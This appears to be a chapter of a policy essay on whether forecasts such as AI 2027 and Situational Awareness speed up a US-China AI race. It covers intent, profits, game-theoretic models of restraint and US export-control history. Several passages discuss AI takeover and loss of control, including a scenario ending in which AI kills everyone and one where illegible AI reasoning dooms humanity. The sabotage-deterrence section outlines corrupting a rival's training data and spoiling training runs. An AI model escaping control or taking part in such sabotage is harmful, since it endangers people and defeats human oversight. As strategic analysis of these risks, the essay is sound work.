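Forecasters usually defend themselves by saying that AI companies and governments were already racing, or soon would be, and that a forecast only lets everyone else see it. They add that they never meant to start a race, and that keeping quiet would also have done harm. These claims need separate tests, because a forecaster's intentions don't determine whether a forecast speeds up a race.

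### Intent and effect

In their footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny mixing prediction with recommendation in order to make *AI 2027* come true: "We emphatically are not doing this". They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which suggests they did not want readers to regard theirs as inevitable.

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander for the scenario's launch and came close to asking whether it might bring itself about. He noted that the good and bad endings differ mainly in whether the Americans slow down, and inferred that the authors thought racing China was a mistake. "Not saying that," Kokotajlo replied. He didn't want China to get superintelligence first. He thought the United States would give China the lead if it stopped alone and lose control of its AI if it raced at full speed, so it had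 to find a middle course.

Patel also warned that China would be more likely to race if it saw Washington nationalise the laboratories. Kokotajlo said he shared the worry but still leaned towards nationalisation, because he had lost faith in the companies. Alexander said his view depended on who was in charge. Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* "an epistemic project", meaning an attempt to predict the future.

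He did want the forecast to have an effect, though. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he wrote it partly "to sort of wake up the world". Kokotajlo and colleagues also hoped that researchers tempted to let AI reason in a form people can't read would remember that this choice doomed humanity in the scenario. This hope for a self-defeating forecast fits the footnote, but it also shows that they expected some readers to act on what they read.

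Merton's bank would have failed whether the person who started the rumour was malicious or mistaken. Intent can still matter indirectly, because people believe a sincere forecaster more readily than one with something to sell, and this can make a sincere forecast more influential. Alexander joined the project partly because Kokotajlo had been willing to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI stock for the right to criticise the company, which Alexander took as a strong sign of honesty. Aschenbrenner is easier to discount because he was launching an investment firm when Patel interviewed him in 2024.

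Alexander was also one of the scenario's first readers. He had thought about AI for more than a decade, but he told Patel that the draft made everything much more concrete, and that it now seemed obvious there would be an arms race with China in that situation. He is only one reader, and a sympathetic one, but if the draft could make a race seem obvious to someone who knew the subject so well, it could probably do the same for an official new to it.

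Readers could also come away with a more urgent forecast than the authors held. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings about the date.

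Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't expect to have much influence. Within a few weeks, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In their round-up of criticism, they answered objections about tariffs, benchmarks and research bottlenecks, but not the objection that the scenario might help to fulfil itself.

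### Profits and working products

Forecasters' intent and reach would matter less if the race would happen without their forecasts. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to persuade investors to spend $1 trillion on data centres, but that they could be persuaded to spend $100 billion and would spend the trillion if that paid off. He said ordinary economic competition would exist even without the fear of China. Mowshowitz, commenting on the Patel interview, similarly thought AI was so economically valuable that somebody would deploy it widely unless people coordinated to prevent it.

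Alexander gave the race more weight. He told Patel that without an arms race, a data centre full of AI geniuses might have to wait for permission to act in the wider economy. If he is right, profit alone would not produce the speed that *AI 2027* predicts, at least once AI leaves the laboratory.

Critics can also reply that an expected profit is itself a forecast. The commentator Anton Leicht argued that technology companies and governments were gambling on predictions about AI, and that continued progress would require them to gamble more and more. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that investors were already "beating at their doors", and gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company with a $30 billion valuation and no product. But investors in such a company are paying for a prediction, so the example supports the critics at least as well, although it doesn't show whose prediction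 the investors believed.

Investing in a method takes less faith once a product shows that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The company published charts showing that o1's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose steadily with more training and, separately, with more time to think. It hid the model's raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but anyone could see from the charts that both were good uses of compute.

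DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, and Google released one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the full model, R1, with its weights and a paper on its training. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained an ordinary language model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, and the model's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. The paper made public the kind of methods that American laboratories had been trying to keep from their rivals.

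This episode allows a rough comparison between an essay and a release. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that *Situational Awareness* had already predicted that models would use more compute while producing answers. The public therefore saw the same idea twice in about three months, first as a forecast and then as a product, and the rival models appeared only after the product. The charts also suggested that the idea would keep working with more compute, which the essay could only predict.

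The timing doesn't prove that o1 was the cause. DeepSeek's preview came two months after o1 and five months after the essay, and either gap is long enough to train a model of this kind. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, before the essay or o1 came out. OpenAI's release may therefore have led DeepSeek to put more resources into work it was already doing. A month-by-month record of how DeepSeek divided its compute among projects would help settle this.

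A more serious weakness of the defence is that even if profits and working products are enough to cause intense competition, forecasts could still speed it up and turn competition for customers into a race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies could protect their secrets better by keeping research teams apart and limiting access to model weights, but mostly choose not to because it would slow them down relative to their rivals. Fear of rivals clearly affects what these companies do, though the rivals they have in mind may be other American companies.

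### What silence would cost

Many people inside the leading companies would have expected something similar even if nobody had published either forecast, as Kokotajlo pointed out to 80,000 Hours. *AI 2027* seems less wild to them than to outsiders, and he wanted outsiders to know what the companies thought they were building.

In the interview with Patel, he described what could happen if only the companies and the White House knew. In the scenario, the leading company decides in early 2027 to frighten the president with demonstrations of what its AI can do. It then uses his alarm to lobby for less red tape and for measures that slow its competitors. Congress and the courts know little about this. Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials suggests the idea isn't far-fetched. An official who has never seen a public forecast, or any criticism of one, would struggle to judge a private one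 from a company that wants money or favours.

Kokotajlo had once favoured secrecy because he hoped, like Aschenbrenner, that a responsible leader would use its lead to work on safety. He came to doubt that a company with a three- or six-month lead would do so. He also thought secrecy would leave the technical problem to perhaps ten alignment experts inside the leading company, when it needed 100 or 500 in different organisations who could check each other's work. Many academics could help but were not doing so because they did not yet take superintelligence seriously.

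William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make a more general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that this would bring many problems besides loss of control, such as new weapons and seizures of power. Some of these problems can wait until more capable AI is available to help, but for others the opportunity to act will have passed by then. For example, countries might agree to share power while each still fears that it could lose, but a country that has already won has little reason to sign. Countries would need to believe that an intelligence explosion was possible before it began, so somebody would have to tell them.

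Critics of *AI 2027* have questioned whether forecasts this uncertain can help people prepare. The blogger titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong theoretical support or testing against data. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that without a model people would fall back on "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. It compares the team's work to military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody can predict such a war precisely. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that most people are underreacting to AI.

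That may be true of most people, but a race depends on a much smaller number. If a few ministers and executives overreacted to a forecast, the result would be a race even if millions of other people ignored it. Publishing a forecast also doesn't stop companies from lobbying in private, and may even help them by giving them an independent source to cite.

The argument that silence is harmful justifies warning people early, but it gives much less support to choices such as putting a single year in the title or making a Chinese rival central to the plot. MacAskill and Moorhouse could make their case for early preparation without either.

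### Waking up anyway

Aschenbrenner can admit that his essay influences people and still defend it. He expects governments to recognise the importance of superintelligence whatever he writes, because AI will become too impressive to ignore. If he is right, an essay can change only which government recognises it first, and he would like that to be the American one. Kokotajlo likewise told 80,000 Hours that many companies and governments were already recognising its importance and would continue to.

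A public essay is a poor way to alert only one side, since Chinese officials can read it too. Suppose, with invented dates, that Washington would have started taking AI seriously in 2027 and Beijing in 2028, and that the essay brings both dates forward by two years. Washington is still a year ahead, but the race starts in 2026 instead of 2028. The extra two years could be valuable if the governments used them to negotiate, but Aschenbrenner didn't want to offer Beijing a deal until an American victory was clear.

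Kokotajlo observed that governments can also wake up to different degrees. He expects them to eventually see a rival's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as a country would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear weapons programme. He thinks they could fear it even more, because there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons and none against using superintelligence. A government could learn from o1 and R1 that AI was improving quickly, but neither model is evidence that a rival with a lead of a few months could destroy that government. Officials would believe that only if they had an argument about how AI will develop, which fast-takeoff forecasts provide.

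Patel raised a similar doubt. He asked why a president who had seen AI do the job of a remote worker would conclude that superintelligence was close, when he could expect only a better remote worker in a couple of years. Kokotajlo said he was uncertain, but that the scenario's president comes to believe this partly because the company sets out to alert him. This weakens Aschenbrenner's defence, because even in *AI 2027* governments don't reach the conclusion entirely by themselves. It also strengthens the argument against silence, because if independent forecasters don't tell the president, a company with its own interests may.

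Aschenbrenner's record on politics is another reason for doubt. Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. If governments are slower to react than he assumed, essays like his have more time to make a difference.

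### Finding someone who did not need the forecast

A researcher could test the defence by looking for people who joined the race before the forecast appeared, or who joined without believing it. If they moved as quickly as everyone else, the forecast probably did little to speed up the race.

The researcher would first have to decide which forecast to test. A company that began work in 2016 could not have been reacting to *Situational Awareness*, but its founders might have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Publication dates can also mislead, because many people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out. Kokotajlo also drew on his experience at OpenAI. If an AI company later behaves as the scenario predicted, its staff may have followed the forecast, or Kokotajlo may have learned of their plans while working with them.

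It is also hard to infer from a company's disbelief that forecasts didn't influence it. Suppose a cloud computing company's executives think an intelligence explosion is nonsense but double their spending on data centres. If they did so to keep up with a competitor whose executives do believe in an intelligence explosion, the forecast influenced them indirectly. A disbeliever who moved first, or whose main rivals were also disbelievers, would be convincing evidence that companies would race without the forecast. The researcher would also have to measure how fast each disbeliever moved, since a forecast could speed up a race that was going to happen anyway.

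DeepSeek passes part of this test because its algorithm came out before both forecasts, so neither can have prompted its development. But DeepSeek's stated aim from its founding in 2023 was to build AGI, so its founders already believed AGI was within reach, and an older forecast may have helped convince them.

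## The case that frightening forecasts lead to restraint

A government that believes superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power has a reason to want it first, but also reasons to fear building it. A rival might attack before the work is complete, or the government might lose control of the system. Several writers argue that officials who took fast-takeoff forecasts seriously would hold back because of these dangers. A forecast of a race could then help prevent one, and people who fear a race might want more officials to believe the forecast.

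### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the two premises of the case for racing and try to show that they count against it. One premise is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual improvement. The new system must also defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. The other premise is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The argument concerns states that would race only to stop someone else from dominating them.

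If both premises hold, a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike first. It might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not have noticed what is at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its project, but enormous data centres and power supplies are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and the Americans don't have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use to work on safety.

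The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat the world's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control, though they don't estimate how likely that is. The sudden jump that makes the advantage decisive would also leave little time to test whether safety methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could end American democracy. The few people controlling it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried, secret project would also give voters and legislators little chance to set limits in advance. The risk should worry Americans who want to race to protect democracy from China, but it gives Beijing no reason to hold back.

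Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", as in the security dilemma game above, where each would race only if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so even poor inspections could provide enough assurance.

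In another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It also regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally disastrous whether or not China can control it. Katzke and Futerman expect the United States to build, despite a 10% risk to human survival. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. In the earlier example, a state could tolerate an almost 89% chance that its rival was racing. The trust that restraint requires therefore depends heavily on the payoffs, which nobody knows.

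Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's other forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would need the very largest data centres and would be separate from the rest of the economy. But a company can automate AI research with the same models and chips that it uses to serve customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary product development.

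### A game with two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how much fear it takes to stop a race. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing to the rival −60, and loss of control −100 to both. If both hold back, each gets 0. Both governments believe there is a chance *p* that people will lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it.

If both race and nobody loses control, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 20 on average. Racing together is therefore worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 20 − 120*p*. The same method gives the other values.

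| Outcome for one state | Value | At *p* = 10% | At *p* = 30% | At *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 20 − 120*p* | 8 | −16 | −52 |
| It races alone | 100 − 200*p* | 80 | 40 | −20 |
| It holds back alone | −60 − 40*p* | −64 | −72 | −84 |

When *p* is below one sixth, both states would rather race than agree to stop. Between one sixth and one half, both would prefer a pact to a race, but each would do better by breaking the pact while the other kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and warnings of danger don't end it unless they raise *p* to one half. Above that level, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a pact can hold if each state trusts the other.

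The more a state fears the risk, the less it needs to trust its rival to keep the pact. At a risk of 60%, a state should keep the pact only if it is at least 62% sure that its rival will too. At 80%, it needs to be only 21% sure.

A state never benefits from holding back alone. If its rival is racing, it gains 80(1 − *p*) by racing too, which is positive unless disaster is certain. In this game, fear can therefore make an agreement stable, but it can't give either state a reason to stop first.

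### When the forecast also raises the prize

A forecast of a fast takeoff usually makes AI seem more dangerous, which raises *p*, but it also makes winning look more valuable. Suppose winning is now worth 200, while losing is still worth −60. The states then prefer racing to a pact until *p* reaches 41%, up from 17%, and each would keep a pact only if *p* is above 67%, up from 50%. Two governments that put *p* at 60% would have kept a pact before reading the forecast, but afterwards each would gain 20 by breaking it.

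If the forecast also makes defeat look worse, with a payoff of −160, both governments again prefer a pact to a race once the risk passes one sixth. But the temptation to cheat depends on the prize, not on how bad defeat would be, so the pact still holds only when the risk is above 67%. Governments therefore want an agreement they can't rely on across a much wider range of risks.

In general, a pact holds when *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. If human extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good, the threshold drops to about 9%. A forecast that doubles both *V* and *D* doesn't change the threshold.

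This formula also helps explain why Katzke and Futerman are so hopeful. They assume that states want security rather than dominance. If winning is worth nothing beyond the security a state already has, *V* is zero and a pact can hold at any level of risk. But Aschenbrenner and the White House want an American victory, which makes *V* large.

Doubts that AI would give one country a decisive advantage make restraint more likely. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if nuclear deterrence survives, even a country with far better AI could not easily impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. If this cut both the prize for winning and the harm from defeat to a fifth of their original values, a pact would hold once the risk passed one sixth instead of one half. The forecast most likely to produce restraint may therefore be one in which AI is very dangerous but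 not very useful for defeating rivals.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

States might also hold back because they expect their rivals to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They don't trust a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

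Some proponents of this view argue that a country has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control and endangers everyone if it doesn't. The threatened country could start by spying on the project, then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil the training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, use missiles. Burying the data centre would protect it from some of this, but construction could take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. A government that expects such attacks has little reason to begin a superintelligence project.

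In the game above, the threat of sabotage would matter most at middling levels of risk. At a risk of 30%, a state that breaks a pact gains 40. If being caught leads to sabotage, which leaves the state with −20 instead, breaking the pact is no longer worthwhile once the chance of sabotage is above two thirds.

Forecasts could help establish this kind of deterrence, which requires governments to believe that superintelligence is close and could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go through with an attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop it, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A convincing forecast could therefore make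 both the threat more credible and war more likely.

Deterrence also needs a line that both sides recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what counts as escalation and to build data centres far from cities. But a company might speed up its research a little each month while selling ordinary products, and no single month's progress would clearly justify sabotage. A rival could strike too early and start a war over ordinary commercial work, or wait too long.

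### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed model in which two states choose between racing and pausing to make AI as safe as possible. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that pauses still has some chance of winning.

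The outcome depends mainly on *C*, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. It also depends on the capability gap between the two states, how much better winning is than losing, and technological uncertainty. The paper describes this last factor as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the equations, it determines how reliably a lead, or a decision to race, turns into victory. The table gives the results for two equally capable states.

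| Conditions | A mutual pause holds if *C* is at least | Pausing alone pays if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage from winning, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When *C* is below both thresholds, both states race. When it is between them, the states pause if they trust each other, much as Katzke and Futerman describe. When it is above both, each state pauses whatever the other does. Unequal states can also reach what the authors call "subversion", where the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

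Restraint is harder for the country that is behind. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both countries make the same choice, the leader keeps to a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.4, but the laggard does so only once *C* reaches about 2.8. Frightening the leader alone would therefore not be enough to sustain the pause.

A confident forecast of a fast, decisive takeoff is closest to the first row of the table, where restraint requires the most fear. A pause would be easier to sustain if a forecaster persuaded governments that losing control would be terrible and that nobody could be sure of winning. *AI 2027* comes closer to this than *Situational Awareness* does, because in its race ending the AI kills everyone, including the winners.

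A state can benefit from pausing alone in this model, though never in the simpler game, because it may still win and would then cause no catastrophe. The assumption that a paused state can still win is also the model's main weakness as an argument for a ban. If both states pause, one still wins safely, so what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium resembles a careful competition. A lasting ban would give neither state the prize, and the model doesn't show that they would accept such a ban.

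Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. None of this evidence shows how a president would weigh that fear against the fear of losing to China.

### The "suicide region"

Others argue that governments can be terrified of superintelligence and still race to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might similarly accept a risk of losing control above 10% rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the Manhattan Project's first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere.

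*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region". In an ordinary market, nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But a government that fears total defeat might still build a dangerous AI, because it would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival built one first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose AI is worth *V* to the first state to deploy it, deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *π*, and each state loses *D* in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. Both face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so a state prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

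For example, suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe does 100 in damage and the AI has an even chance of being safe. A state does better by leading than by following once the prize is worth 20, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is at least 120. Between these values, a state deploys AI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If the catastrophe does 200 in damage, the upper value rises to 220 but the lower one stays at 20. In Tan's model, a more frightening forecast therefore widens the range in which states act against their own interests, without making them more cautious.

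Fear can even make a state hurry. Suppose a state believes the AI has a 60% chance of being safe if it deploys the AI itself, but only a 50% chance if its rival does. With the original catastrophe cost of 100, deploying the AI instead of its rival lowers the state's expected loss by 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The state would rather deploy than let its rival do so even if the prize were almost worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and suggests that leaders of AI companies are already in it.

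The harm from losing control also cancels in the two-state game if the rival is sure to race, so a state never gains by holding back alone. But it doesn't cancel if the rival will hold back too, because then nobody builds the dangerous system. Tan compares only leading with following, so his model omits the case where neither state deploys. RAND researchers did include a choice between cooperation and racing, and found that cooperation could be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeded the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once it is under way.

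If both are right, the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Alarm could prevent a race while each government still believes the other might stop, but once each is sure the other won't, alarm might do nothing or make things worse. A forecast in which China is certain to race would then encourage Americans to race, even if it also made them more afraid of AI.

Tan would guarantee the follower a share of the benefits rather than rely on fear. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a share of about 45% would be enough to make states wait until deployment was worth the risk to both of them. But a country with a decisive advantage could probably break such a promise, so the guarantee would have to be in place before anyone won.

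### Unequal rivals and safer technology

In the two-state game, a state that holds back alone lets the other finish. But real competitors are rarely evenly matched, and they can sometimes wait and try again. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard may therefore do best to wait, even without an agreement, if it can use the time to catch up and learn how to make the technology safer.

The two models give more similar results for safety research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes an effect called risk compensation, in which states that have avoided the riskiest technologies start using them once they become somewhat safer. The same can happen in the two-state game. If a race would carry a 60% risk of disaster, two states that trust each other keep their pact, so nobody builds superintelligence and the chance of disaster is zero. If a safety breakthrough reduces that risk to 40%, each state has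 a reason to break the pact. Both then race, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%.

This complicates a sensible proposal by Rendall and colleagues, who want countries to share solutions to AI safety problems even with their rivals. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would clearly help two states that were going to race anyway. But if only fear was holding them back, a partial solution could be worse than none. The same reasoning gives forecasters who want restraint a motive to exaggerate the danger, which is one reason officials may discount their forecasts.

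Better information about a rival's progress can also do harm. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Openness usually reduces overall risk, except when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. That exception could be a problem for Katzke and Futerman, who rely on inspections and assume that superintelligence would be decisive.

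*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also describes a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is of certain sizes. A forecast of decisive advantage could raise those rewards and so rule out a deal that would otherwise have worked.

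### Companies that change their plans

A forecast can also fail because companies read it and protect themselves, even if no government is frightened into a treaty. Leicht made this argument in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, soon after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, asking why companies would keep spending vast sums on superintelligence if they expected foreign spies to target them and the government to take over, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

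He thought companies might improve their products enough to stay competitive while avoiding any advance dramatic enough to alarm the US government. Few companies could afford to pull far ahead of the rest, and those that could might struggle to justify it to shareholders. The companies would be showing restraint without any concern for safety, and their belief in Aschenbrenner's forecast would make it wrong. But this would happen only if executives feared a government takeover more than they feared their competitors. If they expected generous government contracts instead, the forecast would give them a reason to speed up.

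Leicht found another possibility more alarming. Companies might hide their progress to avoid nationalisation, for example by understating what their models can do, or by saving up compute and skipping a generation or two of models. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project would be wrong in this case too, but AI would advance in a sudden jump and outsiders would have less time to test it. Leicht admitted that he didn't know how many leaders of AI companies shared Aschenbrenner's expectations, but if many did, Washington could mistake their secrecy for restraint.

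## Whether the forecasts moved Washington

People in Washington had been talking about an AI race with China for seven years when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A decision that favoured speed is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a forecast of a fast takeoff had any effect. Officials may have feared an intelligence explosion, or they may only have wanted richer companies and better weapons than China's. The two motives often lead to the same policy, and officials don't always say which one they had.

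### Before "Situational Awareness"

Altman's 2017 pitch about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" seems to have achieved little. OpenAI got its billions from investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

Other executives talked about China without mentioning AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country brought new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Lobbying may have helped, though the armed forces would probably have bought more AI anyway as it improved.

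Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to The Washington Times (2021), the commissioners told Congress in March 2021 that the country "must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

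But the commissioners did not have a takeoff in mind. They wrote in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* that AI is not a single breakthrough and that the race for AI supremacy is unlike the space race to the moon. They compared AI to electricity, which Thomas Edison called a "field of fields". They wanted to win the race but did not think it had a single finish line. Self-interest may explain some of the commission's urgency, since industry insiders made up much of its membership and it recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers.

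### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling China their most powerful AI chips. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, which the Commerce Department official responsible for the rules discussed three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

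Neither ChatGPT nor *Situational Awareness* can have caused the October 2022 chip export controls, because ChatGPT came out the month after them and *Situational Awareness* 20 months after. Older ideas about takeoff could have contributed. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for NSCAI and researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, ran that institute.

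The public justification was broader. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that earlier controls had only tried to keep rivals a few generations behind. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Sullivan was concerned with "force multiplier" technologies, including AI. A government could want the largest possible lead because it feared a superintelligent rival or because it wanted better missiles.

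Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage became popular ideas in Washington policy circles. It says key Biden officials grew more worried about AGI, and US policy came to centre on using chips to keep China from reaching AGI first. This is the strongest American evidence that takeoff beliefs affected policy, but Transformer doesn't quote an official who says that such a belief led to a particular rule. Its strongest quotation, from Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior team, is about beating China at AI and doesn't mention takeoff speed.

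Many of these ideas were circulating before Aschenbrenner wrote about them. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, started a programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 (*On the Geopolitics of AGI*). In March 2024, Fortune reported that the investor Marc Andreessen was worried about an AGI arms race with China and poor security at American laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project could work, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. If so, his essay could have influenced officials by spreading an argument and making it vivid, even though much of it was not new.

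### A call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The timing and the analogy make this the most promising place to look for Aschenbrenner's influence. However, the commission can only advise Congress, which did not set up the programme.

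In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the commission's evidence that China was "racing towards AGI", as commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The commission's definition of AGI was also confused, requiring it both to be "as good as or better than" humans and to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely argued that if the commissioners had better evidence, it should have been in the report, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

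Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios that when he proposed the recommendation, he urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time. He didn't want to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This helps explain what Lovely found. Kuiken could make his case without evidence of a Chinese AGI project because he saw the lack of evidence as a danger in itself.

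Kuiken also said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be the "first mover". Both ideas appear in *Situational Awareness*, but he didn't name the essay or any other forecast. Axios didn't ask him about one either, at least in the condensed interview it published, so we can infer little from the omission. His proposal to hire AI companies under contract resembles Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but Washington also buys most of its weapons that way.

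Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely with a different objection. He asked what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders, seeing that AGI was possible, started a crash programme of their own. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek support for air strikes on them, sell China access, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern thought advocates of racing had no plan they would be willing to carry out, and that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

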